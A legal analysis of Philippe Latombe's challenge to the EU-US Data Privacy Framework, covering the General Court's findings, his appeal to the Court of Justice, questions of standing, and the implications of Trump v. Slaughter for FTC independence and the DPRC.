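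Suppose a man in Lille applies for a loan and a computer program refuses him. If his French bank made the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR applies because the bank is established in the EU. It still applies if the bank sends his file to a certified American company that scores applicants on the bank's behalf. It also applies if an American lender without a European office offers loans to people in France, because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour.

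Article 22 no longer protects the man if he is planning to move to Boston and applies from Lille to a lender there that does not offer loans to people in the EU. The court called such cases residual and pointed to two American consumer credit statutes, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They give consumers a form of right to an explanation and a right to contest the decision. The court also cited laws against discrimination in employment and housing, and rules on automated systems in medicine.

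Article 22 gives the man in Lille a default right not to face a fully automated decision, while the American credit laws, as the court described them, give him recourse after one. The court considered these protections similar enough, which is plausible for credit. Outside the sectors it listed, the court identified no comparable American protection and said only that automated decisions were less likely there.

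The court's list of cases also seems incomplete. A French company might transfer customer data to a certified American company that uses it for its own purposes. If the American company neither offers anything to people in the EU nor monitors them, the GDPR may not apply to its automated decisions. This situation is not among the court's remaining cases, which it described as those in which certified companies collect data directly in the EU.

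The Commission had relied on a study it ordered in 2018 to show that automated decisions were rare. The study found no evidence that companies certified under Privacy Shield were making such decisions. Latombe called it outdated because it concerned a scheme that the Court of Justice had since struck down, and because it did not account for the extremely rapid growth of automated services based on artificial intelligence.

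The General Court answered that nothing in the study had led the Court of Justice to strike down Privacy Shield. It conceded that the study described the situation in 2018, not 2023, but said a Commission report of October 2019 had confirmed the study's findings. According to that report, a limited number of certified companies made fully automated decisions, generally without legal or other effects on people. Latombe had offered no evidence of such decisions since 2018 and had not adequately explained why progress in AI made the study irrelevant.

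The court's conclusion is understandable given the evidence before it, since Latombe made a general claim and apparently gave no examples. But that evidence was weak support for the Commission's finding. The newest of it was almost four years old when the Commission adopted its decision, and the 2019 report, unlike the study, acknowledged that some companies were making automated decisions. Accepting such old evidence is also hard to reconcile with the strict review that Schrems I requires. Fahey called the review "light-touch" and thought that the judgment's focus on the past might prove fatal to it. She mentioned American federal agencies' growing use of AI to make decisions about individuals, but Latombe's plea concerned decisions made by companies.

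### Data security

In his final plea, Latombe argued that the DPF imposes no security duties on companies when they merely consult Europeans' data. The DPF requires companies to protect personal data when they create, maintain, use or disseminate it, and companies that leave the scheme must keep following its principles for as long as they store, use or disclose the data. Neither list includes consulting data, which the GDPR expressly treats as a form of processing. The General Court replied that the DPF need not repeat the GDPR's wording, and that "using" data includes consulting it because nobody can use data without first gaining access to it. It dismissed the action and ordered Latombe to pay the Commission's costs as well as his own.

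## What has happened since the ruling, and what must the Court of Justice decide?

Latombe told the news agency AFP on the day of the judgment that he intended to appeal, according to ARY News' *EU court upholds Europe-US data transfer accord*. He lodged the appeal on 31 October 2025, and the Court of Justice had not ruled by mid-November 2026. It must decide whether the General Court made the legal errors he alleges, and perhaps whether he had the right to sue. A separate dispute began on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the FTC without cause. Latombe's appeal does not cover that ruling.

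### Why Latombe appealed

Latombe explained his reasons to the news site Euractiv, as heise online reported. He repeated his objections to the DPRC and to untargeted data collection by agencies such as the NSA. He also wanted to press the Commission and the member states to create a lasting, legally secure framework. The Business Software Alliance, an American lobby group, thought the General Court's ruling already provided that security and welcomed its "stability and reassurance".

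Latombe also complained that President Trump had weakened the safeguards President Biden introduced. He will find that complaint hard to use on appeal, because the General Court considered only the law and facts as they stood in July 2023, and he does not challenge that rule in any of his published grounds.

By March 2026 Latombe was chairing a National Assembly inquiry into France's dependence on foreign digital technology. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 13* (2026), Max Schrems told him at the inquiry's 26 March hearing that the EU and the United States had agreed on the word "proportionality" but not on its meaning. Schrems also said that Latombe's action would help to clarify such questions. That may be optimistic, since the published grounds do not directly raise the meaning of proportionality.

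### The four grounds of appeal

Latombe asks the Court of Justice to set aside the judgment and annul the adequacy decision or, failing that, to send the case back to the General Court. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) summarizes his four grounds of appeal.

His first ground concerns the rules for appointing and dismissing DPRC judges, which the General Court considered sufficient to ensure their independence. Latombe alleges an error of law, a manifest error of assessment, inadequate reasons and distortion of the evidence. The last allegation matters because, in an appeal on points of law, the Court of Justice can normally reopen findings of fact only if the General Court distorted the evidence. Latombe will have difficulty showing distortion, because he did not contest much of the General Court's description of the DPRC when he had the chance.

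The second ground is more promising. Latombe argues that the General Court was wrong to treat guarantees of independence as enough to make the DPRC a tribunal "established by law", whatever kind of text created it. This is a question of law that the Court of Justice can answer without new facts, and the General Court's answer went further than the precedents it cited. If Latombe wins on this point, the United States would presumably need to give the DPRC a firmer basis in legislation, because better rules for the judges would not fix the problem.

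In his third ground, Latombe attacks the finding that American agencies need no prior authorisation for bulk collection. He alleges that the General Court:

- misread Schrems II as requiring only judicial review after the fact
- wrongly dismissed both *La Quadrature du Net* judgments as irrelevant
- drew the wrong conclusion from the Strasbourg ruling in *Big Brother Watch*

The Court of Justice wrote Schrems II and the two *La Quadrature du Net* judgments, so it can settle what they require, including the question of timing that Schrems II left unanswered.

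Latombe's fourth ground concerns the president's power to secretly add to the purposes for which bulk collection is permitted. He says the General Court contradicted itself and misapplied *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* when it accepted that power.

Latombe did not appeal against the General Court's findings on automated decisions or data security, so the Court of Justice will not review them. The findings on automated decisions by American companies were the only part of the case in which artificial intelligence played a role.

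The law firm WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* notes that the Court of Justice has historically been more sceptical of American surveillance than the General Court. That record consists mainly of Schrems I and Schrems II, and the United States has since changed the rules that the court criticised in those cases. Even so, the General Court may have left the Court of Justice plenty to examine. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Future of the EU-U.S. DPF* records a panel on 5 November 2025 at which Joe Jones, research director at the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed that the General Court had kept very close to the Commission's own findings on surveillance and redress.

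### Did Latombe have the right to sue?

The Commission had argued that Latombe's action was inadmissible because he lacked standing, had no interest in bringing the case, and was challenging a part of a decision that the court could not separate from the rest. The General Court did not rule on these objections. It relied on *Council v Boehringer* (2002), which lets EU judges dismiss an action on its merits without first deciding whether it is admissible, if the proper administration of justice justifies doing so.

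When Latombe first sued, Jones had identified admissibility as the first obstacle he would face, in the IAPP's *EU-U.S. data adequacy litigation begins*. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which Latombe used to go straight to the General Court, lets private persons challenge an act addressed to someone else in only two situations:

- The act is of direct and individual concern to them.
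- It is a regulatory act that is of direct concern to them and does not entail implementing measures.

An act directly concerns people if it changes their legal position by itself and leaves no real discretion to those who carry it out. Individual concern is harder to show. Under the *Plaumann* judgment of 1963, the act must affect applicants because of characteristics or circumstances that distinguish them from everyone else. Plaumann, a German company that imported clementines, failed this test because anybody could do the same. The exception for regulatory acts removes the need to show individual concern. It covers acts of general application that the EU did not adopt as legislation, and the adequacy decision appears to be one.

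Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble who took part in the November 2025 panel, thinks Latombe fails in both situations. Latombe is one of millions of people whose data companies may send to the United States, so nothing distinguishes him individually. Christakis also thinks the decision is not of direct concern to Latombe, because it permits transfers without requiring any. A company can rely on another legal basis or keep its data in Europe, so any harm to Latombe depends on the company's commercial choice.

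The argument about individual concern is strong under existing case law. Latombe could win only if the Court of Justice considerably relaxed the *Plaumann* test or applied the exception for regulatory acts. The test has many critics, and *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* urges the court to reconsider it.

Christakis's argument about direct concern is more open to challenge. The choice he describes belongs to companies, and Latombe cannot stop them from using the decision. Once a company uses it, no authority has to approve the transfer. But Latombe would probably have to show that the decision actually affects his data, and he offered no evidence of that when he asked for interim relief in 2023.

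Christakis also doubts that the Court of Justice can postpone the question of standing as the General Court did. In his view, *Boehringer* is a shortcut for obviously weak cases, whereas the General Court needed nearly 190 paragraphs to reject Latombe's. He adds that standing is a matter of public policy in EU law, so the Court of Justice must examine it even if no party raises it. If it finds that Latombe had no right to sue, he says, it cannot then comment on the DPF, because that would be a "disguised advisory opinion".

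The other two panellists expected the court to reach the merits. Jones thought it would see itself as a guardian of privacy and would not dismiss such an important case for lack of standing. Kenneth Propp, who teaches EU law at Georgetown University, also thought the judges would be eager to decide the substance, though aware that they might cause another transatlantic crisis. Both predictions are about the judges' attitude and leave Christakis's legal objections unanswered.

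The uncertainty favours the Commission. The Court of Justice can annul the adequacy decision at Latombe's request only if it accepts that he was entitled to sue, so he has to win on both standing and substance.

The Commission may have fewer allies than before. Jones recalled that a group of member states had regularly intervened to defend earlier transfer arrangements, but warned that nobody could take this for granted now. Ireland is the only member state listed as a party in the notice of appeal. American trade associations may also apply to intervene, according to WilmerHale.

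### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Latombe's case is about intelligence agencies' access to data. The DPF also regulates what companies do with data, and the Commission relied mainly on the FTC to enforce those rules. A company that joins the DPF publicly promises to follow its privacy principles, and the FTC can act against it for breaking the promise.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls Into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026), one of them received a notice stating that continued service would be inconsistent with the administration's priorities. The notice alleged no misconduct, although federal law allowed the president to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Both sued, and Slaughter continued the case alone after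 Bedoya resigned.

The Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. On 29 June 2026 it overruled that decision and held that the limit violated the separation of powers. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes rules, enforces them and decides cases, and that the president must be able to control those who exercise such power.

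In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published the same day, Schrems's organisation, noyb, called on the Commission to withdraw the adequacy decision. Its argument relies on Article 16(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 8(3) of the Charter, which require an independent authority to supervise data protection. A non-EU country must offer essentially equivalent protection, so noyb concludes that it needs an independent supervisor too. The Commission treated the FTC as that supervisor, and the FTC has now lost its independence.

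noyb stressed that the Commission relied on the FTC 259 times in its decision. The number shows how prominent the agency is in the DPF, but it seems to count every reference to the FTC, not just those to its independence. The passages that matter most are recitals 58 to 60, where the Commission described the FTC as independent and mentioned the limits on dismissing its commissioners. After *Slaughter*, that description is no longer correct.

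The consequences in EU law are less certain. Under Article 45(2)(b) GDPR, the Commission must "take account" of whether a country has independent supervisory authorities that function effectively. That wording makes independence one factor in the assessment, whereas noyb treats it as a requirement. The Charter supports noyb's reading, because a regulation cannot lower the Charter's requirements. The Commission could reply that equivalent protection does not require identical institutions. Neither Schrems I nor Schrems II settled the matter, because the Court decided both cases on the basis of government surveillance.

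Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) is closer to noyb's view. It says the transfer regime is in peril because the assumption that the FTC is independent no longer holds, and that a repair is possible but unlikely.

### Does *Slaughter* affect the DPRC?

If *Slaughter* also removed the independence of DPRC judges, it would affect the central issue in Latombe's case. In noyb's letter to the Commission of 30 June, *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), Schrems argued that it did. He reasoned that if the US constitution prevents Congress from creating an independent executive body, a president cannot create one by internal order. He added that any president can revoke such an order at will, and that *Slaughter* applies equally to the PCLOB.

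Christakis, Propp and Swire, in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, disagree for three reasons.

1. *Slaughter* concerns limits that Congress imposes on the president. The DPRC's independence comes from limits that the executive imposed on itself. *Slaughter* did not disturb *United States v. Nixon*, the Watergate precedent that makes such limits binding while they remain in force.
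2. The Supreme Court expressly left open whether the law may protect judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary federal judiciary, such as the Tax Court. The DPRC also decides individual cases and resembles those courts more than it resembles the FTC.
3. The ruling concerned principal officers, and the Supreme Court left in place older cases that allow protection for "inferior officers". DPRC judges probably belong in this group, since a department head appoints them and they have a narrow task.

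These reasons answer the first part of Schrems's argument well. His claim that no independent authorities remain in the United States goes further than the ruling. The second part is harder to refute but does not depend on *Slaughter*, because the executive could already repeal its own rules when the General Court decided Latombe's case. Christakis and colleagues reply that the Attorney General would have to give reasons and follow a public procedure to repeal the regulation. That would slow a repeal but not prevent it. They helped develop the idea of basing the DPRC on executive rules, so they are defending a design they have supported since 2022.

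Propp had been more worried in November 2025. He told the panel that the DPRC's independence might become untenable if the Supreme Court adopted a very strong version of the theory that the president must control the whole executive branch. By signing the later article, he in effect concluded that the court had not gone that far.

*Slaughter* also complicates Latombe's second ground. If Congress created the DPRC by statute, opponents could now argue more easily in court that Congress has no power to protect its judges from dismissal. The United States might therefore find it difficult to give the DPRC both a statutory basis and secure judges, even if Congress were willing to act. Christakis and colleagues had foreseen such lawsuits and think the DPRC's basis in executive rules has proved more resilient than its critics expected.

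### How the authorities responded

A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had "taken note" of *Slaughter* and would analyse its implications. A month later, on 31 July, the chair of the European Data Protection Board wrote to Commissioner Michael McGrath, asking the Commission to "closely assess" whether the ruling affected how the adequacy decision works. *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026), as the letter is titled, called independent supervision "one of the key elements" of adequacy and quoted the Commission's description of the FTC commissioners' protection. The board did not conclude that the decision was invalid or ask the Commission to suspend it.

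Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* says it is unclear how the Commission answered the letter. Two of the officials responsible for the DPF responded to the criticism at an IAPP congress in November 2026. Alex Greenstein, who directs the programme at the US Department of Commerce, saw no practical impact. He said that the FTC remained "fully able and obligated" to enforce the law and that its existing orders against companies continued. He added that few disputes should ever reach the FTC. A person whose data a certified company misuses first complains to the company, then to an independent dispute body, and can also go to binding arbitration.

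Greenstein shows that the FTC still has its powers, but noyb objects that the president now controls the people who use them. The agency could therefore hesitate to act against a company the White House favours. Greenstein's point about the earlier steps is stronger, because those steps give individuals some recourse that does not depend on the FTC. But they deal with individual complaints, and noyb argues that no other American body could replace the FTC as a general public enforcer.

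Speaking for the Commission, Louisa Klingvall said the matter was under "ongoing assessment" with American officials and that *Slaughter* chiefly concerned the commercial side of the DPF, not government access to data. Christakis and colleagues reached the same conclusion, but they expressly left open whether the commercial side could survive the loss of an independent FTC. An adequacy decision has to cover both sides, so a serious defect in either could invalidate it.

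Klingvall added that the ruling does not affect other ways to transfer data, such as standard contractual clauses. WSGR Data Advisor was more cautious, advising companies that use the clauses to consider whether their risk assessments still hold, because many had relied on the FTC being independent. Klingvall's view fits Schrems II better, because the check required by that judgment mainly concerns government access to data, and European authorities supervise the exporter. Christakis and colleagues note that people in the EU could still use the DPRC if the adequacy decision fell on commercial grounds, because their access depends on a separate designation by the Attorney General.

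### Schrems's planned challenge

None of Latombe's published grounds concerns the FTC. He lodged his appeal eight months before *Slaughter*, and an appellant cannot change the subject of the case in the Court of Justice. Review is also limited to the facts of July 2023, when *Humphrey's Executor* was still good law. One possible answer to this limit is that the Supreme Court said it was only recognising "what has been clear for a century", which would mean the commissioners' protection was already unconstitutional when the Commission relied on it. But the Commission could hardly have ignored a binding precedent in 2023.

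Schrems therefore intends to raise the issue himself. In his June letter, he called a lawsuit a last resort and asked for an orderly repeal with transition periods, so that companies would not lose their legal basis overnight as they had in 2015 and 2020. Rath (2026), in *Datentransfers in die USA*, reported on 9 July that Schrems had announced an action before the Court of Justice. He cannot file one there directly, and the two-month time limit for asking the General Court to annul the 2023 decision expired long ago. He will almost certainly have to start with a national authority or court again, which could lead to a reference to the Court of Justice. That route is slower, but it avoids the problem of standing that threatens Latombe's case. It also gives Schrems a better chance of relying on *Slaughter*, because the Court of Justice took later events into account in Schrems I.

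Schrems told the IAPP in August 2026 that his lawyers were drafting the challenge, and he had not filed it by 19 November, according to Duball. By then more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the DPF. Klingvall said the Commission would wait for the judgment in Latombe's case and continue to defend the system.
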